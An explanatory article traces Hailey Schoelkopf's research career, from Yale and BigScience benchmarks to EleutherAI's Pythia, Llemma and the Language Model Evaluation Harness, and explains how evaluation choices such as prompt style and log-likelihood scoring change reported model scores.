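# Hailey Schoelkopf: from evaluation work at EleutherAI to Anthropic

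## Yale, BigScience and the route to EleutherAI (2019–2022)

Hailey Schoelkopf is a machine-learning researcher known for her work on two projects at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research institute. She came to EleutherAI by way of Yale, where she was an undergraduate, and BigScience, an international project that built an open multilingual language model. At EleutherAI, she co-led the development of Pythia, a family of language models built to study how such models learn. She was also co-lead maintainer of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, open-source software that runs many tests on many models. She later moved to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

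### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. For a text made of tokens x₁ to x_T, the model computes the probability

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

which is the chance of each token given all the tokens before it, multiplied together. (The notation follows Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*.) A model that predicts well enough can also answer questions, since the right answer is a likely continuation of the question.

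Training usually happens in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, runs the prediction exercise over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A user then gives the model a prompt, which is the text it will continue, including the wording and layout of any question.

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A common rule for multiple-choice questions is log-likelihood scoring, in which the software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer and counts the most probable one as its choice, without the model having to write anything. Small details of such a rule can greatly affect the results, as EleutherAI found in early 2022 while testing a model on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with answers lettered from "a" to "d". Scoring the full text of each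 answer instead of its letter raised the results about as much as increasing a model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

### EleutherAI before she joined

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. According to EleutherAI's own history, it focused in its early years on giving people access to large models when almost none were public. Its volunteers published a training corpus called the Pile on New Year's Day 2021 and the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J later that year. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022 and was, at its release, the largest language model that anyone could freely download. EleutherAI (2021) also defended this work on safety grounds, arguing that companies have an incentive to play down the risks of their models and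 that outside researchers could not study those risks without models of their own.

After GPT-NeoX-20B, the group nearly stopped. Leahy left to found a company, Gao joined OpenAI, and many remaining members worked on projects run by other organizations, which drew more people away. Stella Biderman, one of its leading researchers, spent the summer of 2022 planning its revival as a non-profit institute, and it incorporated as one in early 2023. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and still works mainly through the public Discord server.

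### Yale and the LILY Lab

According to her résumé, Schoelkopf studied at Yale from August 2019 to May 2023 and earned a B.S. in computer science and mathematics, with distinction in the major. Her profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, lists her as a member of Yale's LILY Lab, the language-technology group that Dragomir Radev led. She and Radev co-authored two benchmarks from this period, both of which pair ordinary English with a formal language that a computer can check.

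The earlier one, *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), tests deduction. It contains 1,430 conclusions, each attached to one of 487 sets of premises, and a model must label each conclusion true, false or unknown. One set of premises lists the six types of wild turkey, states that Tom is a wild turkey, and rules out five of the types for him. It is therefore true that Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey, false that he is an Eastern wild turkey, and unknown whether Joey is a wild turkey, because no premise mentions Joey. Each sentence also has a version in first-order logic, the notation of "for all x", "and", "or" and "not", so that an inference engine could verify the labels.

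The dataset took its 35 authors and their annotators 980 hours. Writers started 304 of the stories from random Wikipedia pages and the other 183 from templates that chain valid syllogisms together, filling in the blanks with real-life categories. Reviewers found factual errors or bias in 39.2% of the stories and rewrote them. A later revision of the paper reports that GPT-4 scored 53.1% on the template-based stories and describes that as slightly better than random. That description seems harsh, since guessing evenly among three labels would score about 33%, but the result was still poor for what was then the strongest public model.

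The other benchmark, ProofNet, tests autoformalization, the translation of mathematics from textbook prose into code for a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs mechanically). *ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Piotrowski, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) contains 371 problems, mostly from standard undergraduate textbooks, each with an English statement, an English proof and a formal statement in the proof assistant Lean 3. A human expert had to grade the models' translations, because there is no general method for checking whether two formal statements have the same mathematical content.

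Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, formalized 13.4% of the statements correctly when its prompt contained a dozen worked examples. The team then used the model's first attempt to find the four most similar statements among 90,530 in Lean's mathematical library, and added those to the prompt. Accuracy rose to 16.1%, and the share of outputs that Lean accepted as well formed rose from 23.7% to 45.2%. Codex translated Lean into English correctly 62.3% of the time. Formalization was harder because it required stating assumptions that the exercises left implicit. For example, an exercise about orthogonal complements makes sense only in a space with an inner product, which a student would infer from context, but Codex declared a plain vector space.

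Schoelkopf signed this paper with two affiliations, EleutherAI and Yale College. The team used computing power from EleutherAI to fine-tune two small models on mathematical text, starting from a development version of Pythia. Given examples in the prompt, neither model formalized any statement correctly. The scores are now of historical interest, since developers have long since replaced Codex with far stronger models and Lean has moved to version 4. However, *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026) still cites the benchmark.

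### BigScience

BigScience grew out of a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Hugging Face and French language researchers started the project and then opened it to others. More than 1,200 people registered, and they divided the work among 30 groups. Their main product was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, which they trained for about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors. Its training text covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao and colleagues list Schoelkopf among the contributors to evaluation and interpretability. Her résumé lists her as an independent researcher in BigScience from March to November 2022 and describes two projects that built on BLOOM.

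**BLOOMZ.** Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions helps it with tasks outside the fine-tuning set. That work was mostly in English. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, asked whether the benefit carries over to other languages. They fine-tuned BLOOM models of 560 million to 176 billion parameters on up to 13 billion tokens, and did the same with mT5, a multilingual model from Google. They used three sets of training data:

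- English tasks with English instructions;
- tasks in 46 languages with English instructions, which produced the main models, BLOOMZ and mT0;
- the same multilingual tasks, with many of the instructions machine-translated to match the language of the task.

They then tested the models on task types they had kept out of fine-tuning, such as choosing the right ending for a story.

Fine-tuning on the English set alone produced some transfer to other languages, improving the largest BLOOM model by over 50% on multilingual sentence completion. Fine-tuning on the multilingual set gave still better results, even on English tasks. On one benchmark of textual inference, the translated instructions raised BLOOMZ's accuracy with human-translated prompts by roughly four points but lowered it with English prompts by about as much.

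The most surprising result was that BLOOMZ improved on tasks in languages nobody had meant to include in its training, such as inference questions in Thai. The team searched BLOOM's training text and found traces of these languages, so the paper's phrase "never intentionally seen" is accurate, but "never seen" would be wrong. Thai made up about 0.006% of the text, or some 20 million tokens if that proportion held throughout.

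The fine-tuning also made the model worse at some tasks. Most of the training answers were short, so BLOOMZ tended to produce short output, and its solutions to programming problems had 70% fewer characters than BLOOM's. The share of problems solved at the first attempt on a standard coding test fell from 15.5% to 12.1%. Forcing a minimum output length recovered some of the lost quality in translation.

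The contribution statement credits Schoelkopf and four others with the training and evaluation code, and lists her among nine people who supplied prompts or datasets. Muennighoff and Adam Roberts trained the models. Her résumé mentions evaluating multilingual prompts and experimenting with a training variant in which the model reads the whole question at once, instead of strictly left to right, before it answers.

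**BLOOM+1.** The second project asked how to add a language to a model after pretraining, when starting again would cost too much. BLOOM had left out Russian and Korean, among many others. Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM+1*, added eight languages one at a time: German, Russian, Bulgarian, Thai, Turkish, Greek, Korean and Guarani. To imitate a shortage of data they used at most 100,000 text samples for each, and they compared three methods on models of up to 7.1 billion parameters:

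| Method | What changes in the model |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | All the original parameters, through more next-token prediction in the new language |
| MAD-X adapters | Small new layers between the existing ones; the original parameters stay fixed |
| (IA)³ | Short lists of learned numbers that scale the model's internal signals up or down; the original parameters stay fixed |

Continued pretraining worked best on the smallest model, in line with earlier studies of models that size. Above 3 billion parameters, the two methods that train far fewer parameters worked better. The new language's script and word order made little difference, but the amount of text made a large one. The paper estimates that a language needs around 100 million tokens, and with less than that some adapted models did worse than plain BLOOM. That amount is hardest to find for the languages most in need of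 help. Guarani, the only truly low-resource language of the eight, had just 30,000 sentences and improved only on the larger models.

The larger BLOOM models predicted Russian text better after continued pretraining than with adapters, but answered questions in Russian less well. This matters for testing models because prediction quality was a poor guide to usefulness here.

The team ran each experiment once and did not have the resources to try the 176-billion-parameter model, so the reversal at 3 billion parameters rests on single runs at a handful of model sizes. Schoelkopf, the second author, implemented the parameter-saving methods with Zheng-Xin Yong and Lintang Sutawika, and was one of nine people who ran the training and tests. Newer open models have since overtaken the BLOOM family, and fine-tuning on instructions in many languages has become common practice.

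### Many prompts for one task

In both projects, a model's score depended on the wording of the prompt. BigScience's evaluators therefore wrote several prompts for each task and reported the results for all of them. Le Scao and colleagues explain that people wrote the prompts before BLOOM's release and did not tune them on any model. The aim was to show the performance a new user could expect, rather than the model's best.

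For this, BigScience used its own version of EleutherAI's harness. It drew on PromptSource, a shared library of prompt templates, and could run one task under many templates and compare the scores. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) recall in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that most BigScience papers used it to report a distribution of scores. For BLOOMZ, the team picked five prompts at random for each dataset and reported the median score.

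The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a benchmark has J questions and a researcher has I templates, and let Y_ij measure how well the model does on question j under template i (1 for right and 0 for wrong, say). The score under template i is the average

S_i = (1/J) · Σ_j Y_ij,

and the spread of S₁ to S_I shows how far the result depends on wording. BLOOM+1 contains a small illustration of what can go wrong with a single template. Every model did badly on a Korean paraphrase test, and the authors concluded that the template was probably at fault.

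The drawback is that a full evaluation takes I times J runs. *State of What Art?* (2024) called for multi-prompt evaluation as a general practice, based on 39 tasks. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) showed how to estimate the whole distribution from under 5% of the runs. EleutherAI's main harness now supports PromptSource directly.

The concern still applies to newer models. In *Augur* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored 0% under one prompt and 73% under another, on the same questions with the same scoring code. There were only 11 questions, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. It arose because fine-tuning had tied the model's output format to one prompt.

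### Joining EleutherAI

Biderman became heavily involved in BigScience in mid-2022, when she was looking for people to restart research on EleutherAI's Discord server. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, the collaborators she met there included Schoelkopf, Sutawika and Colin Raffel, who all later became prominent in EleutherAI's projects.

Schoelkopf started as a research scientist at EleutherAI in September 2022, two months before her BigScience work ended and eight months before she finished at Yale. In the same retrospective, she attributed her arrival to being "in just the right place at just the right time". Biderman had opened a channel on the server for a project about how models change during training. That project, Pythia, was Schoelkopf's first major work for the group.

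## Training open models for research: Pythia and Llemma (2022–2024)

Schoelkopf led Pythia with Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, who became her main collaborator. The two also co-authored a study of memorization, the paper on the mathematics model Llemma, and a guide to the cost of training. Biderman was also a lead scientist at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton at the time, according to *How EleutherAI Trains and Releases LLMs*, a May 2023 episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent.

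### Why existing models were not enough

By 2022 researchers knew that larger models predict text better and the improvement follows a regular curve. They knew much less about how a model develops during training. Suppose a large model shows a bias that a small one lacks. Size may be the cause, but the two models may also have been trained on different text, or on the same text in a different order. Researchers also can't tell from a finished model when the bias appeared.

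In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) checked six model families and found that none allowed a clean comparison. OPT's developers had not released its training data. EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo models differed from each other in data, data order and design, although researchers often treated them as a consistent set. BLOOM came closer, but its developers had skipped some passages when training became unstable, so its models were not all trained on exactly the same text. Most families also had few checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. GPT-Neo had at least 30 for every size, but no other family had more than eight.

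### The design of Pythia

Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order. Training took 143,000 steps, each using 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before the first step, one after each of steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and one after every 1,000 steps. It also released a tool that rebuilds the text used in any step, so researchers can look up exactly what a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint.

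A second set of eight models has the same design but was trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, which the team had removed. This left 207 billion tokens, so training went through the text about one and a half times. Earlier studies had found that removing duplicates improves models, but Pythia's two sets showed no clear benefit. This may mean that the Pile's repeated text was of unusually good quality.

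The team put consistency ahead of performance and used some settings that it expected to hurt the smaller models. Those models still did about as well as OPT models of the same size. For example, the team trained models under a billion parameters with four to eight times the usual amount of text per step. This caused no problems and made training much faster, because the team could spread the smallest model over 32 GPUs instead of four.

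Biderman conceived and organized the project. Schoelkopf trained the models, converted and uploaded all the checkpoints, planned the study of gender bias and helped write the paper, according to the contribution statement. According to Schoelkopf's résumé, the training used up to 256 accelerators, and the paper was selected for an oral presentation at ICML 2023, a major machine-learning conference.

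In the first public version of Pythia, the team trained three models on twice as much text per step as the others. For the two largest models, it also used a different schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. The team did not expect these small differences to affect its findings, but Pythia was supposed to remove such inconsistencies. The team therefore retrained both sets of models, repeated its experiments and replaced the public models on March 31, 2023. Training took 544,280 processor-hours in total.

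### Three case studies

The paper includes three experiments that no earlier model family would have allowed.

The first tested whether the pronouns in the training text affect gender bias in the finished model. The team returned to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7% of the total) before the end of training, changed the masculine pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones, and repeated the rest of the training. It did this for four model sizes, and for the 1.4-billion-parameter model it also repeated the last 21%.

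One test used sentences about people in two occupations, such as a mover asking a librarian where some books were, and asked the models whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score was the share of cases in which the model gave the stereotyped pronoun a higher probability, so 50% meant no bias. The new pronouns lowered the score at every model size. The largest of the four models, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favoring the stereotype to favoring its opposite. Bias also fell on a second benchmark, but the scores were noisy and the team could not tell whether the models or the benchmark caused the noise. General reading ability hardly changed.

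Because everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that the pronouns in the data used late in training influence what a model learns about occupations. It is weaker evidence that changing those pronouns is a way to remove bias, since a model that prefers the opposite stereotype is still biased.

The second experiment asked whether a model memorizes more of what it read recently. Several of the authors expected so, because the model would have had less time to absorb late passages into its general knowledge. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorized passages in each batch of training text and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random but at a steady average rate:

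P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

Here n is the number of memorized passages in a batch and λ is the average. A single value of λ fitted the 12-billion-parameter model very well. If late passages were easier to memorize, as Biderman and colleagues had expected, λ would have risen during training and a single value would have fitted badly. A developer therefore cannot protect private text by moving it to the beginning or end of training. Biderman and colleagues still suggested putting it at the beginning, so that the developer could test for memorization before paying for the rest of the training.

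Lintang Sutawika ran the third experiment, which was on word frequency. Earlier researchers had found that models do arithmetic better with numbers that are common in their training text, but lacked the checkpoints to see when this difference arises. Sutawika had the models multiply numbers from 0 to 99 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often the first number had appeared in the text up to each checkpoint. In the 12-billion-parameter model, with four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers was 13 points higher than on the rarest tenth after 13,000 steps, and 76 points higher by the end of training. In the 160-million-parameter model the gap never reached 12 points, mainly because that model got most of the answers wrong. Results on trivia questions were similar, with larger models improving most on subjects that appeared often in the text.

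The paper describes a "phase change" after step 65,000 in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The change looks more gradual in the multiplication figures, where the largest model's gap was already 29 points at step 39,000 and 47 at step 65,000. Frequency may not be the only cause, because some of the most common numbers, such as 1, 2 and 10, are also the easiest to multiply by.

These results come from one training run for each size and dataset. The team considered repeating the runs from different random starting values, but estimated that 25 versions would cost about $10 million. Oskar van der Wal and colleagues, including Schoelkopf and Biderman, later repeated the runs for five smaller sizes, up to 410 million parameters, in *PolyPythias* (2025). They trained each size nine more times with new starting values and a new data order. Training followed much the same course in most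 runs, with a few outliers.

### Forecasting what a model will memorize

The idea of testing for memorization early led to a separate study, *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes a hypothetical engineer who is about to train a large model on text that includes some sensitive passages and wants to predict, using little compute, whether the model will memorize them. Schoelkopf was the fourth of seven authors.

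The study used the same 32-token test and gave each passage a score:

score = (1/32) · Σ 1[S_i = G_i], for i from 33 to 64,

where S_i is the i-th token of the training passage, G_i is the token the model produced in that position, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. A passage counts as memorized only if the score is 1. For example, a model that receives "Their email address" and continues with the exact address from its training text has memorized that sentence. The team tested only the beginning of each passage, because running the full training text through seven checkpoints would have cost more than training the models.

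The researchers had expected scores to fall off smoothly, as they would if the model had a fixed chance of getting each next token right. Instead, there was a large spike at 1. The model had therefore memorized many passages whole, which suggests that the cutoff at a perfect score is less arbitrary than it looks.

They then used smaller models and early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model to predict which passages that model would have memorized by the end of training. Precision is the share of the predicted passages that the final model memorized. Recall is the share of the final model's memorized passages that they had predicted.

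| Predictor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, fully trained | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, fully trained | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion parameters, fully trained | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12 billion parameters, 16% through training | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12 billion parameters, 72% through training | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| 12 billion parameters, 86% through training | 94.3% | 91.6% |

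If a small model has memorized a passage, the large one almost certainly will too. But the engineer needs to know that a passage won't be memorized, and for that recall matters more. The paper's main result was negative, despite the word "predictable" in its title. The 1.4-billion-parameter model missed almost half of what the large model memorized, and the 70-million-parameter model missed four fifths. Recall rose above 90% only after most of the large model's training budget had been spent.

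The study does recommend how to use a limited testing budget. Below about 1% of the final model's computing budget, a partly trained larger model gave the best recall. Above about 10%, it was better to use the smallest model that could take up the whole budget without training on more text than the final model would.

An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the early checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The authors corrected the figures and rewrote their conclusions. They shared drafts on EleutherAI's Discord server, and in the acknowledgments they thank three readers for finding errors and questioning assumptions.

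The results held for the Pythia models trained without duplicate text, but the team had no other suitable model family to test. The team also did not consider what the passages were about. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) addressed this by training a separate model to predict memorization from the text itself. This model's predictions were more accurate for large models and for passages that had not been memorized, which is the case the engineer cares about most.

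### Llemma

Schoelkopf's other large training project was a model for mathematics. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set out in *Llemma* to match Minerva, a mathematical model that Google had described but never released. Zhangir Azerbayev, the first author, had also led ProofNet. The contribution statement lists Schoelkopf under evaluation and, with Azerbayev and Keiran Paster, under model training. According to her résumé, she led the large-scale training.

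To build Llemma, the team continued pretraining Code Llama, a model that Meta had trained on 500 billion tokens of computer code, on mathematical text. This text came to 55 billion tokens: 29 billion from scientific papers, 15 billion from mathematical web pages and 11 billion from code, including formal proofs. To set the proportions, the team ran short trials with different mixtures and chose the one whose model best predicted a set of competition problems and solutions. The final mixture drew most heavily on the web pages. The team also added a small amount of general text and code to keep the model from becoming too specialized.

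Training ran on 256 graphics processors and produced models of 7 and 34 billion parameters. The table gives scores on two standard benchmarks, GSM8k (school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems). The scores in the last column are based on each model's most frequent answer across 256 attempts at each question.

| Model | GSM8k | MATH | MATH with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 10.5% | 4.5% | not tested |
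| Llemma 7B | 36.4% | 18.0% | 33.5% |
| Minerva 8B | 16.2% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Code Llama 34B | 29.6% | 12.2% | not tested |
| Llemma 34B | 51.5% | 25.0% | 43.1% |
| Minerva 62B | 52.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva 540B | 58.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The comparison with Code Llama is the most reliable, because the team tested both models with the same software, and it shows that the mathematical text made a large difference. Llemma also beat the Minerva model closest to it in size, and its larger version nearly matched a Minerva with almost twice as many parameters, but the largest Minerva remained well ahead. The Minerva comparisons are less exact because those scores came from Google's own paper, which did not give the prompt for GSM8k.

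About 7% of the MATH test problems shared a run of 30 words or symbols with the training text. The team examined 100 of these matches and found the correct answer on half of the web pages. The overlap does not seem to have inflated the scores. On the hardest problems, for example, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.1% of those with a match and 6.4% of those without.

Llemma could also write formal proofs. With three examples in the prompt, the smaller model proved 26.2% of a set of competition and undergraduate theorems in the proof assistant Lean, about the same as a system that other researchers had built specifically for Lean. AI systems have since advanced well past this level. In 2026 they prove research conjectures that had been open for decades, and several of the proofs have been checked in Lean. Llemma's more lasting contribution was the open release of its models, data and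 code, none of which was available for Minerva.

### The arithmetic of training

Projects of this size depend on knowing the cost in advance, but large companies tended to keep their knowledge of how to estimate it to themselves. *Transformer Math 101*, published in April 2023 by Quentin Anthony, Biderman and Schoelkopf, set out the rules that EleutherAI's engineers used for such estimates. Anthony, a doctoral student at Ohio State University, was then EleutherAI's head engineer and had tuned the code that trained Pythia. He said in *The Mathematics of Training LLMs*, an interview on the Latent Space podcast, that the post grew out of notes the engineers had been sharing with each other.

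The central formula is

C ≈ 6PD,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, P is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. OpenAI and DeepMind had already proposed and tested it. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. To learn from its error, it must work out how to correct each parameter and also how to pass the error back to the layer before. Each of these takes two more operations, for a total of six.

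The largest Pythia model makes a good example. It has 12 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²² operations.

The team used Nvidia A100 processors, each of which should perform about 120 trillion operations per second in practice, according to EleutherAI's post. At that speed, the training would have taken 50,000 processor-hours, or about eight days on 256 processors. It actually took 72,300 processor-hours, or almost twelve days.

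Most of the difference arises because the Pythia team saved memory by having the processors discard many intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. According to the post, this can add as many as two operations per parameter per token. Using 8 operations instead of 6 raises the estimate to about 67,000 hours, within 10% of the true figure.

The formula does not account for breakdowns. Anthony advised using the smallest number of processors that would finish in a reasonable time, because each extra one is another thing that can fail. The Llemma team planned to train the smaller model for 48,000 steps but stopped at 42,000, when the calculations began to produce invalid numbers. The team suspected unstable training or faulty hardware.

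On her page, Schoelkopf wrote that many of the most important and interesting questions about the current approach to AI are engineering questions. Pythia supports that view, because its experiments worked only after the team controlled the data order, settings and checkpoints, and were willing to retrain everything over small inconsistencies. She also listed an interest in making the results of larger training runs more predictable. The formula predicts only what a model will cost, and in 2024 she took up the harder problem of predicting how well it will score on benchmarks.

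## Making evaluations reproducible: the harness and its lessons (2023–2024)

Leo Gao and other volunteers began the Language Model Evaluation Harness in EleutherAI's early years, before Schoelkopf joined. She and Lintang Sutawika later became its lead maintainers. Version 0.4, released in December 2023, was the largest change during their time in that role. In 2024 Schoelkopf co-wrote a paper on what the maintainers had learned and another on why benchmark scores are hard to forecast.

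### How the harness scores a question

The harness can do three things with a model: compute the probability of a given answer, measure how well the model predicts a whole text, or have the model write an answer of its own. Multiple-choice benchmarks mostly use the first, which is log-likelihood scoring. For a question x and an answer y made of m tokens, the score is

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(y_i | x, y₁, …, y_{i−1}), for i from 1 to m.

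This score is the probability of the whole answer, expressed as a logarithm so that probabilities are added instead of multiplied. The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice.

Each extra token lowers the sum, so the rule tends to favor short answers. Suppose the question is why Earth has seasons, and a model gives the five tokens of "The tilt of its axis" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. Their product is 0.00288, which has a natural logarithm of −5.85. With invented figures for three wrong answers, the results might look like this:

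| Answer | Length in bytes | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tilt of its axis | 20 | −5.85 | −0.29 |
| The phases of the Moon | 22 | −6.83 | −0.31 |
| Sunspots | 8 | −4.61 | −0.58 |
| Clouds | 6 | −6.21 | −1.04 |

The model picks "Sunspots" on the raw score and gets the question wrong. Dividing each score by the answer's length changes its pick to "The tilt of its axis", which is correct. The harness reports both results where they apply, as "acc" and "acc_norm". It measures length in bytes because the number of bytes is the same for every model, while models split text into tokens differently.

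Dividing by length can also skew scores, because it favors long answers with predictable endings. Another option is to subtract the log-likelihood the model assigns to the answer without the question, which removes the advantage of phrases that are common anyway. GPT-3's developers used different options for different benchmarks, so even a well-known score may depend on a choice that few readers notice.

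### Version 0.4

In older versions, adding a benchmark generally meant writing new Python code. Version 0.4 lets users define one in a short configuration file instead. The file names the dataset, gives templates for the question and possible answers, and sets the scoring rule. One file can also build on another. The file for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, is only three lines long because it takes everything else from the file for the easier set, ARC-Easy.

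The package's page, *lm eval*, lists easier sharing of these files as one of the release's main features. Researchers can publish a test that others can run, instead of describing it in a paper and leaving readers to guess the missing details. Each file also has a version number, which the maintainers raise when they make a change that affects scores.

According to the change lists in EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes*, Sutawika contributed the change called "Configurable-Tasks", while Schoelkopf extended the new format to multiple-choice questions and tests of text prediction, and wrote guides to it. Many others took part. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, the record for version 0.4.1 by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, lists 28 people who had contributed for the first time since the previous release.

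The rewrite introduced new errors. Version 0.4.0 sometimes cut off a model's written answers too early, which the next release fixed. Schoelkopf also corrected the standard errors for groups of tests such as MMLU, which has 57 subjects. The old formula treated the differences between subjects' average scores as random noise, which made the results look less certain than they were. Her correction used only the variation within each subject.

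### Lessons from the Trenches

Biderman, Schoelkopf and Sutawika led the writing of *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, which has 30 authors. It first appeared in May 2024. The checklist of advice described below comes from a later revision, which cites work from as late as October 2024.

The paper starts from the "Key Problem" of grading written answers, which requires deciding whether an answer means the same as the correct one even if the wording is completely different. The best automatic tools for this are language models, which are also what the researcher is trying to test.

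One common response is to have people grade the answers, but this is slow and expensive, and style can sway the graders. A second is to automate the grading, either with a formula that counts shared words or with another language model as judge. Formulas miss paraphrases, and model judges have their own biases. A third is to restrict the possible answers, as multiple-choice tests do, so that nobody has to judge their meaning. This is inexpensive and consistent, and it works on models that can't yet follow instructions. However, it reveals little about how well a model writes, which is what most users care about.

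Researchers prompt and score even multiple-choice tests in different ways. The team tested five models on ARC-Challenge in two styles that other researchers had used. In the cloze style, the model gets only the question, and the harness compares the probabilities of the full answers. In the MMLU style, the prompt also lists the answers with letters, and the harness compares the probabilities of the letters. Switching between the styles requires changing two lines in a configuration file.

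| Model | Cloze style | MMLU style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mixtral scored almost 25 points higher with lettered answers, in the MMLU style, than in the cloze style, while GPT-NeoX scored 11 points lower. With four answers to choose from, guessing would score about 25%, so GPT-NeoX and Falcon did little better than chance in the MMLU style. Both scored well above chance on the science questions in the cloze style, so they could evidently pick out some of the right answers but could not connect them to letters.

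Mixing the styles could reverse a comparison. Someone who compared Mistral-7B's score in the MMLU style, which uses answer letters, with Mixtral's cloze score would find the smaller model almost 16 points ahead, although Mixtral scores higher in both styles when the two models are tested the same way. This mistake is realistic because Mixtral's developers did not say how they had tested it on ARC-Challenge. The EleutherAI team could not reproduce their score in the cloze style, but the MMLU style gave results consistent with it.

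Error bars do not solve this. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is roughly

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so GPT-NeoX's score of 38.0% has a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 points either way. That interval describes how much the score might change with a new set of similar questions. It does not cover the effect of changing the prompt, which moved the score four times as far.

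The paper mainly advises researchers to publish their evaluation code and exact prompts, and to rerun other models instead of copying their scores from papers. It also recommends testing whether differences are statistically significant, and reading a small batch of answers before starting a full run, since bugs are common. It recommends releasing the models' answers as well, so that others can apply a new scoring rule without paying to run the models again, even after a company has withdrawn a model.

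### The harness's own choices

A shared tool makes scores comparable, but its users also adopt its maintainers' decisions. The harness generally follows the method of the paper that introduced a benchmark. If the benchmark predates prompting, the harness follows the first paper that turned the questions into prompts, often the GPT-3 paper. The maintainers therefore defer to the conventions of people who train models, so that users can compare their results with published ones. They describe their goal as "orchestration", meaning they want to make many kinds of test easy to run without declaring one of them correct.

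This is sensible for comparing models, but the conventions aren't necessarily good. By default the harness tests ARC in the cloze style, which hides much of what Mixtral can do. The harness's defaults have also changed. Before version 0.4, it showed models the lettered answers in MMLU but scored the full text of each answer. In the team's experiment, Mixtral got 59.7% with that older method and 67.1% when the letters were scored, while GPT-NeoX did slightly better with the older method.

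Scoring written answers is even less reliable, because the harness has to find the final answer in whatever the model wrote. It usually searches for a pattern, so a correct answer in another format can be marked wrong. According to EleutherAI's release notes, after a contributor revised the prompts and the answer-finding code for several tests, Microsoft's model Orca 2, which had not changed, went from 0% to 42% on one set of hard reasoning tasks.

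The harness also ran the tests for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. This gave developers a reason to tune their models to the tests' formats, and some did. Such tuning can raise a model's rank without making it more useful to someone who words a question differently. Publishing a test makes it reproducible but also easier to train for, and the harness has no good way to prevent this.

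### Do frameworks still disagree?

In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, including Biderman but not Schoelkopf, gathered more than 200,000 results in 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. They recall an older dispute over Meta's LLaMA-65B, which had two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, because the testers had used different software. They also found newer discrepancies.

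One involved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The formula is

perplexity = exp(L / N),

where L is the model's total prediction error on the text and N is the text's length. A script that developers use to test compressed models counts length in tokens, while the harness counts it in words or bytes. For Llama-2-7B the script gave 5.47 and the harness gave 8.79 per word, although L was identical. For another model, OPT-6.7B, the figures were 10.86 and 12.29. The gap was larger for Llama because its tokenizer splits words into more pieces, about 1.28 per word on these figures. Neither method is mistaken, but a reader who saw only "perplexity" in two papers could easily think that compression had damaged the model.

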